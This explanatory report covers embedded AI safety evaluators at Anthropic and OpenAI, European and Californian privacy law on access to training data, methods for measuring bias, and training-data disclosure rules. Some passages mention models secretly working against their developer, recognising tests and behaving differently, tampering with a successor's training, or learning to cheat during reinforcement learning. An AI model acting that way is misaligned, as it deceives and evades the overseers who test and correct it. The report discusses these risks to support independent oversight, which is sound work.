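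The two companies were less generous in private negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also worried that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and discussions covered having employees watch them at work and barring them from being embedded at two companies at once. METR later made agreements with both companies, so any ban on being embedded at two companies must have applied to individual staff, if it applied at all.

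Another person told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. A company can therefore redact material in good faith to protect a secret and still remove the best evidence.

### METR inside Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. It said it would let evaluators see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine.

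EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a third-party evaluator, company equipment and workspace. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

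This was a real change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared five days later, but METR had agreed to write it under older terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have redacted any part of their review or blocked its publication. It did neither, but readers would never have heard about a review that Anthropic had blocked.

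Developers can still redact much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. In November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

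Readers of that assessment can see roughly where material was left out, which is much better than removing it without saying so. They still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, because they mostly have its conclusions and can't check the evidence METR inspected.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. They assess alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends, and the systems meant to detect when it doesn't. Some can examine checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training.

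| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
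| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |

Apollo Research has a team of six and four months for its pilot evaluation with OpenAI, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for publishing the findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

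Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out stricter terms for a six-week pilot. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It controls its own report, subject to redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce says the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-like access, and it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

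OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors included time to fix a problem before the findings come out. This is ordinary practice for a security hole that criminals could use at once. The case for delay is weaker for a flaw such as a habit of flattering users, which may have no specific technical fix to wait for. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates such "behavioral flaws" from security vulnerabilities for roughly this reason.

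Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

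On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported concerns that, because of these limits, Apollo could end the four months unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether its safeguards would catch them. An inconclusive report would still be useful if it explained which refusal caused the problem, and Apollo's terms allow that.

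### Why put evaluators inside the company?

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before launch, and during that time the model could do damage or tamper with its successor's training. The danger also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company monitors every copy it runs and how staff respond to alarms.

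Apollo's other reason is that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. An evaluator with access to earlier checkpoints and records of ordinary use can compare the test results with them.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by a large group of researchers, makes a similar case for examining the company as a whole. It also recommends that auditors monitor continuously, because a change to the model or the software around it can make an audit out of date within days.

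These are good arguments for seeing more of the company, but embedding is only one way to do that, and it suits some questions better than others. Someone measuring a gap in selection rates between men and women needs realistic applicants and many queries more than they need to work in the developer's office.

### When the company chooses its examiner

An embedded evaluator has access because the company lets it in. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside.

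Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Both work inside the companies they examine, but a bank supervisor's powers come from law, so a bank can't end its supervision when it dislikes the findings.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company's evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

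METR is therefore willing to embarrass a company that gives it access. But it agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither review shows what would happen if an evaluator concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes rules to reduce the dependence on goodwill. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation under government-approved standards. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business from mandatory audits but would also have to follow these rules.

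The paper also proposes four assurance levels, so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. The first, its recommended baseline for frontier AI, is the best practice as of January 2026. The second, its near-term goal for the most advanced developers, uses more non-public information and relies less on what the company says. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible.

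Accreditation would deal with lenient auditors better than with companies that refuse access. A company could still cancel a voluntary agreement with an accredited auditor, unless a law required it to have one. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a political promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling that pledge and thinks it plausibly does, although the pilot doesn't meet Altman's earlier promise. Goyal and colleagues say the present choice is between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger group of outsiders who are more independent but see less.

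### Do these reviewers see the training data?

Some of OpenAI's assessors see training data. OpenAI lists training and evaluation data among the resources it provides, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, and Apollo's first stage includes "relevant training data". Each assessor gets the data that OpenAI agrees its evaluation needs, which is unlikely to be all of the training data.

METR and Transluce will also see records from training at OpenAI, mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards good results. These records show the model's own attempts, so they could reveal that it learned to cheat, but not which websites or books it learned from or how those sources portray women or older workers.

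At Anthropic, METR's access closely follows that of the company's own risk team. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it can't share publicly, so the published version could well omit anything METR learned about the data.

None of the OpenAI agreements calls for an assessor to look for discrimination. Apollo has a right to see some training data, but its task is to find out whether the model secretly works against its developer. That access would be of little help to an employer that built a CV-screening tool on one of these models and suspected that the model's training data was biased against older applicants.

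## Does privacy law open training data to reviewers or close it?

OpenAI's assessors see some of its training data because the company agreed to show it to them. A European data protection authority can demand training data without the company's agreement, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), if the data includes information about identifiable people, as CVs and most collections of web pages do. But the GDPR also restricts what a company may show anyone else. It is strictest about data on ethnicity, health and religion, which a bias reviewer may need. In practice, the GDPR opens training data to a few officials and makes access harder for most other reviewers.

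### What a data protection authority can demand

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can order a company to supply information. It can also carry out a data protection audit and obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its tasks. Its officials can enter the company's premises and examine its equipment, subject to national procedural rules. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Officials must keep confidential information secret, even after they leave the job.

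These powers apply whether or not an AI system is high-risk. An authority could examine the CV model's licensed CVs today, a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. It could also look for discrimination, because the GDPR requires companies to process personal data fairly. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million, partly because a system that scored childcare benefit claims for risk had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way.

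### What OpenAI told regulators

*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) is the decision on ChatGPT by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The investigation began after a bug in March 2023 showed users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of the data of people in Italy and gathered its evidence through two written requests for information.

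OpenAI's first reply named three sources of training data: the public internet, material licensed from other companies, and contributions from users and hired trainers. Licensors had given OpenAI copies of their material, while OpenAI or other companies had collected the web pages. OpenAI said it had left out websites with large amounts of personal data and had used a Microsoft tool to help remove personal information during fine-tuning. It also attached an impact assessment of the risks to the people whose data it used. The assessment's first draft dated from February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's launch.

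This reply would help a reviewer understand where the data came from, but not how often it portrays older women as incompetent, for example.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. A Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), and the Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court ruled only on a point of jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The ruling therefore doesn't cast doubt on an authority's right to ask for this kind of information.

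According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. Informal pressure had achieved more. Within weeks of the Italian restriction, OpenAI published a privacy notice and let people opt out of training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission got Meta to pause training on public Facebook and Instagram posts for nearly a year. It also opened an inquiry into X's use of public posts to train the Grok models (Irish Data Protection Commission, 2025). These cases were mainly about whether a company could use people's data at all, so they provide little evidence about whether the resulting models are biased.

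For the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), Canadian regulators took written answers from OpenAI's lawyers, interviewed employees, some at the company's headquarters, and spent about six months testing ChatGPT as ordinary users. In describing these methods, they don't mention inspecting a dataset, although they found that OpenAI still had the data and was still training on it. The findings came out three years after the investigation began and covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had replaced long before.

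So the authorities have done much less than their powers allow. Written answers may have been enough for their questions. The authorities may also have lacked the staff to search a dataset this large.

### The right to an explanation

The GDPR also gives individuals the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case on this right is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

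A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had weighted some of her socio-demographic details equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was good.

An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought CK needed to see her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check the company's answer and allowed a small outside audit.

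The Court of Justice held that a company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but the Court did not make the expert's list a general standard. The Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If Dun & Bradstreet gave the operator a different credit assessment from the one it showed CK, it would have to explain the difference.

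The company had also claimed a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally barred access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a rule. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that the ruling is likely to raise questions about when and how companies should consult the authority, and that it gives authorities more work.

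A rejected applicant could use this right if the employer simply followed the CV model's scores. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it, so the model's developer might also owe her an explanation. She might learn that she didn't get an interview because of a two-year gap in her employment, but not whether men with the same gap were also rejected.

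### California's rules

California's privacy regulations give individuals a similar right from 1 January 2027. They apply to businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. These businesses must notify people in advance, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how the system reached its result. They can leave trade secrets out of the explanation, and the regulations, unlike EU law, provide no procedure for an official to examine the disputed material.

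The regulations also require businesses to write a risk assessment for these decisions and for using personal information to train the technology that makes them. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess existing uses. They must submit a summary to the California Privacy Protection Agency, and they must provide the full assessment within 30 days if the agency or the state's attorney general asks for it. The agency can also audit a business without warning.

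A company that supplies such a system must give its business customers the facts they need for their own assessments. A similar rule might have helped New York's auditors when vendors refused to cooperate. But each company still writes its own assessment, so officials who read it learn only what the company says about the data, and checking whether that is true would require an audit.

### Purpose limits and re-identification

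Under the GDPR, a company that collects personal data for one purpose can generally reuse it only for a compatible one. A developer that has trained a commercial product on CVs people uploaded to find work has a weak case if it argues that an audit is a different purpose. Training the product was also a different purpose, and most applicants would probably find a check for discrimination less surprising.

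The risk of re-identification is a better reason for caution. Companies often pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes, but a CV still lists employers, schools and dates that few other people share. Rocher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans correctly in any dataset.

Access is easier for a reviewer who doesn't need the CVs themselves. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised data may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This could cover an auditor who receives only a table of scores and group labels, but probably not one who receives full work histories.

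The GDPR prohibits processing special-category data, which includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not in this category, so a bias reviewer can compare the CV model's results for men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. The reviewer needs an exception to compare ethnic groups or disabled and non-disabled applicants.

### The six conditions of Article 4a

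The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which broadens the exception for bias work. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary. According to the preamble in the Future of Life Institute's text, the permission applies earlier than the high-risk rules so that providers can prepare for them.

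The company must meet all six conditions:

- **(a)** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- **(b)** The company places technical limits on reuse and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- **(c)** It controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality.
- **(d)** The data is "not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
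- **(e)** The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **(f)** Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Most of these are sensible precautions, but condition (e) can destroy evidence. If the CV model's developer corrects a bias against an ethnic minority and then deletes the ethnicity labels, a reviewer who arrives a year later can't repeat the test. The records from condition (f) will explain why the developer needed the labels but may not show whether it used them properly.

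Privacy campaigners think the exception is too wide. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and others, argues that pseudonymisation protects detailed sensitive data poorly because advanced AI tools can easily re-identify people. It also warns that oversight is weak for systems that are not high-risk, since most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to them. Article 74's right to see datasets covers only high-risk systems, so it will fall mainly to data protection authorities to check how companies use this data in other systems.

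The EU's data protection bodies took a milder position while the amendments were still a proposal. Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* reports that they wanted such processing to remain strictly necessary and its scope to be clear. The Commission proposed GDPR changes that go further in the same package as the AI Act amendments. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a new legal ground for processing sensitive data that companies can't feasibly remove from AI systems.

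### Who counts as an "other party"?

The AI Act doesn't define "other parties". The phrase "otherwise accessed" in condition (d) seems to cover looking at the data without copying it, so even a secured laptop in a locked room might not satisfy the condition. That wording is stricter than the summary in the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), "limits on onward sharing", which suggests that some sharing is allowed.

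A hired auditor has the weakest claim to access. Article 4a gives permission only to providers and to the companies that use AI systems, so auditors can't rely on it in their own right. They would have to act as a "processor", the GDPR's term for someone who handles data on a company's behalf and under its instructions. The GDPR doesn't count processors as "third parties", and condition (c) refers to authorised persons without requiring them to be employees, which suggests that a processor isn't an "other party" either.

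The opposing argument is that legislators could have written "third parties" but chose different words. The argument for access also weakens as the auditor becomes more independent, because an auditor who decides alone what to examine and why is no longer following the company's instructions and starts to look like a separate party.

A notified body has a better argument because Annex VII gives it full access to the datasets it needs. The amended Article 10 also requires high-risk datasets to meet Article 4a's conditions, so a notified body has to check whether the provider followed them. But it could do much of that check from the access logs and written reasons, without opening the sensitive data. It is also usually a private organisation that the provider hired, so in ordinary language it is another party.

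A market surveillance authority has a stronger claim to access under Article 74. If condition (d) overrode that right, a provider could withhold the most revealing evidence of discrimination from the regulator by collecting it under Article 4a. The legislators probably did not want this. A provider could still argue that Article 74 covers only training, validation and testing data, and that ethnicity labels it collected for a separate bias check are none of these.

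The data protection authority has the strongest claim to access. Article 4a's conditions apply in addition to the GDPR, which gives the authority access to all the personal data it needs. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, Article 2 says the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, but "without prejudice to" Article 4a. A company could read that as permission to keep even the privacy regulator out. Under that reading, however, no authority could check directly whether the company was protecting the data.

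Condition (d) covers only data that a company processes under Article 4a. The mole program's training photographs are health data, but the company needs a different legal basis to train on them, so condition (d) doesn't stop a notified body from looking at them. Condition (d) would cover a list of the patients' ethnicities that the company compiled only to test for bias, so the notified body might be able to judge skin tone from the photographs but not see the list.

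The final version of Article 77 sends equality bodies' requests through the market surveillance authority, as the Commission had proposed, but it doesn't mention condition (d). An equality body that wanted the ethnicity labels would therefore face the same dispute.

Until a court or the Commission clarifies the wording, a cautious company may keep the labels to itself, run the auditor's code, and share only the totals. Totals for large groups aren't personal data, so this should satisfy condition (d). But the auditor has to trust that the company ran the right code on the right data, unless encrypted or remote computation provides some proof.

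### Inferring which group people belong to

Reviewers can also try to manage without the sensitive data. American lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, so reviewers there often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

P(race given surname and area) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(area given race).

The first factor comes from a census table of surnames, and the second from census figures on where each group lives. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled so that the probabilities for all races add up to 1. The method assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

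Errors in these estimates can hide a real gap. Suppose that 400 white applicants and 400 applicants from an ethnic minority apply through the CV model, and that 30% of the first group and 21% of the second get interviews. If a reviewer assigns a share *a* of each group correctly, and the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets an interview, then

measured gap = (2*a* − 1) × true gap.

At 80% accuracy, the measured rates are 28.2% and 22.8%, so the nine-point gap shrinks to 5.4 points. The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, and a model that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

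In practice, errors in estimating people's race are often related to the outcome being studied, and can then exaggerate a gap between groups. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested estimates based on location against mortgage applications where the applicants' race was known. Assigning applicants to a racial group when their estimated probability of belonging to it passed a threshold generally overstated the racial gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold. One reason is that estimates based on location are most confident for people in highly segregated areas, whose loan outcomes may differ from those of the rest of their group. Counting each applicant partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities, tended to understate the gap.

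In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn and colleagues estimated taxpayers' race from names and addresses because the US tax agency doesn't record it. They calculated the disparity in audit rates in two ways, one likely to be too low and the other too high, and found that Black taxpayers were audited at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

That range is wide, but the disparity is large at both ends. If the disparity were smaller, the same relative uncertainty would be a serious problem, because an impact ratio between 0.60 and 0.97 could mean severe discrimination or almost none.

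Inferring ethnicity from surnames is harder in Europe, where many countries have no official statistics on ethnicity. It may not avoid the legal restrictions on special-category data either. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation falls into that category, and the same reasoning probably applies to ethnicity inferred from a surname.

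### Synthetic data and volunteers

Condition (a) requires companies to consider synthetic data first. The simplest kind is an invented test case. In 2024, for example, Wilson and Caliskan put names associated with different groups on more than 500 CVs and had language models match them to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and women's names in 11.1%.

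Changing the names on CVs requires no information about any real applicant's ethnicity, and it gives good evidence that a model reacts to names. But the 85.1% is the share of tests that showed a preference, not the size of a gap in hiring. The method also misses discrimination that works through other facts, as it would if the CV model penalised a postcode where many members of a minority live.

A company can instead generate a synthetic copy of the real dataset, with artificial people who follow roughly the same statistical patterns. If the copy blurs the link between ethnicity and interviews, the impact ratio will be wrong. This is a particular risk for small groups because the generator has few examples to learn from. The copy can include ethnicity only if someone already has the real labels. Synthetic data also does not guarantee privacy. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso found in *Synthetic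 Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022) that it either failed to protect some of the people in the original data or lost much of its usefulness, and that it was hard to predict which.

Volunteers can report their own ethnicity, which avoids guessing, and their explicit consent can provide a legal basis under the GDPR. But the people who volunteer may not be representative. Suppose the employer surveys the 400 minority applicants after the decision, and half of the 84 who got interviews reply, but only a quarter of the 316 who didn't. The survey will contain 42 successful applicants and 79 unsuccessful ones, a success rate of 35%, when the true rate is 21%. If white applicants reply at the same rate whether or not they succeeded, their measured rate will stay at 30%, and the model will appear to favour the minority.

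A reviewer could avoid this by recruiting people in advance and running their CVs through the model, though the panel may not resemble real applicants. The panel also has to be large. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a nine-point gap runs from about −3 to 21 points, so the reviewer couldn't rule out a gap of zero. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from about 5 to 13 points.

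A smaller panel can still show how often an inference method is wrong. Elzayn and colleagues checked their estimates this way, using North Carolina voter registration records in which people had stated their own race. A reviewer of the CV model could ask a few hundred volunteers for their ethnicity, compare the answers with the estimates from their names, and correct the figures for everyone else. The correction would be reliable only if the method makes similar mistakes for people who don't volunteer.

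## What must be published about training data, and does publication help?

A company that can't show its training data to outsiders can usually still publish a description of it. California requires such descriptions from developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and the European Union requires them from developers of general-purpose models. Neither law applies to the CV model or the mole program, which only score their inputs. The descriptions matter for bias review mainly when someone builds a hiring or medical product on a model such as GPT-6 or Grok.

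### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before offering Californians a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one (*Civil Code section 3111*). It covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. Small companies and developers of open-weight models get no general exemption, according to the newsletter Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Additional Generative AI Bills Touching Training Data*.

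The summary must cover twelve topics. Four describe the datasets: their sources or owners, how they serve the system's purpose, roughly how many data points they contain, and what types. Four concern rights and privacy: whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it includes personal information, and whether it includes aggregate consumer information. The other four are whether the developer cleaned or processed the data and why, when it collected the data, when it first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law exempts systems that serve only security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity.

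None of the twelve topics covers which groups of people the data represents, although concern about discrimination was one reason for the bill. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill's history. The California Labor Federation supported it partly because employers might use AI to hire and evaluate workers. After industry objections, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and later narrowed the bill to generative AI. The narrowing excluded tools like the CV model, which were among the Federation's main concerns.

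AB 2013 doesn't name an enforcement agency or set a penalty. It would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. A private person can sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure, and can win only an injunction or restitution. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013, which remains in force while xAI challenges it in court.

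### The EU's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One of its stated aims is to help companies that build on a model to judge how diverse the training data is, so that they can prevent discrimination.

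How much a provider must reveal depends on the source:

- **Public datasets:** the name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- **Licensed data:** only whether the provider has any, and of what type.
- **Other private datasets:** names only if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
- **Scraped websites:** the crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
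- **User and synthetic data:** the products that collected the user data, and the AI models that generated the synthetic data.

The provider doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. It reports the total size of each type of data in one of three bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a ten-thousandfold range. The provider describes demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. The campaign group Open Future had asked for precise figures on size and composition. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it says the Commission recognised anti-discrimination as a legitimate interest but watered down much of the detail.

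The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine providers that breach it, up to the same maximum as for refusing an evaluation. It can check whether a summary follows the template, but it won't check whether the provider used a particular work.

### What OpenAI and xAI disclose

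OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its public systems in five short paragraphs. It lists the three sources OpenAI had already named to the Italian regulator (public data, partners, and users and trainers) and adds synthetic data. The summary gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and says some of it may be personal or copyrighted. According to Popular AI, xAI's California summary also uses broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

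The EU template produces more information than California's requirements do. The table compares OpenAI's California summary with its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the viewpoint of someone reviewing a hiring tool built on that model. Common Crawl, in the first row, is a free public archive of web pages.

| A bias reviewer's question | California summary | EU summary |
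|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Broad categories | Similar categories, plus Common Crawl and three of the models that made synthetic data |
| Which websites supplied most of it? | No answer | Kinds of site, such as "region-specific portals" |
| Which languages does it cover? | No answer | "Strong English coverage" and many others, without shares |
| How does it portray women or older workers? | No answer | No answer |
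| What did filtering remove? | Some personal information | Some personal information, illegal content, and material that failed unspecified quality and safety filters |

OpenAI also says experienced professionals created examples of office work for GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer would want to know whether any of those examples involved choosing between job applicants and, if so, whom the professionals chose.

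Some of the gaps come from how OpenAI filled in the template. The template calls for a list of domains, but OpenAI described categories of website. The template also has yes and no boxes for whether the provider has commercial licences from rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* is similarly general, listing "creator-sourced content" and "curated or custom datasets" among the company's third-party data.

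### Who has complied?

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for EU summaries in January 2026. They found four from smaller developers and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also found a similar document from Microsoft that wasn't labelled as an EU summary.

They graded these five with 242 checks. Each check scores 1, 0.5 or 0 and is weighted by importance. The weighted scores combine into one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document on its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%.

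The grades show how well a provider filled in the template, not how much an outsider learns about the data. The company Bria scored 95% for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data. The graders couldn't see any provider's training data, so a false summary could get a high grade if it was complete and plausible.

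The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that by 7 August, just after enforcement began, the researchers had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. Average grades were mostly C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Many said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained.

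By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including at least one from each of the six developers that had published nothing in January. GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Grok 4.5 got C for both. The lab also listed 46 models whose summaries it couldn't find, 14 of them from Google. That list is preliminary, and Google sometimes publishes one document for a family of models, so some of the gaps may reflect disagreement about whether one summary can cover several models.

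The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Enforcement probably explains much of the increase in summaries, but most of them still lack detail.

### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on data transparency rest on three fallacies, which they describe as gaps.

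The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. Shen and colleagues identified the least information that would serve each of the common aims. A description of a dataset is enough to tell people whether it contains personal information, but they would need to be able to query the dataset to find out whether it contains their own. A reviewer would need a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represents the population.

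This is a strong criticism of publication as a tool for bias review, but it applies less to the AI Act as a whole, because Article 74 will give market surveillance authorities access to the datasets behind high-risk systems. Those authorities can then inspect the data for representativeness. California has no equivalent for the systems AB 2013 covers. Shen and colleagues add that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. For instance, a developer can give more weight to examples from a small group during training without having to mention it in any summary.

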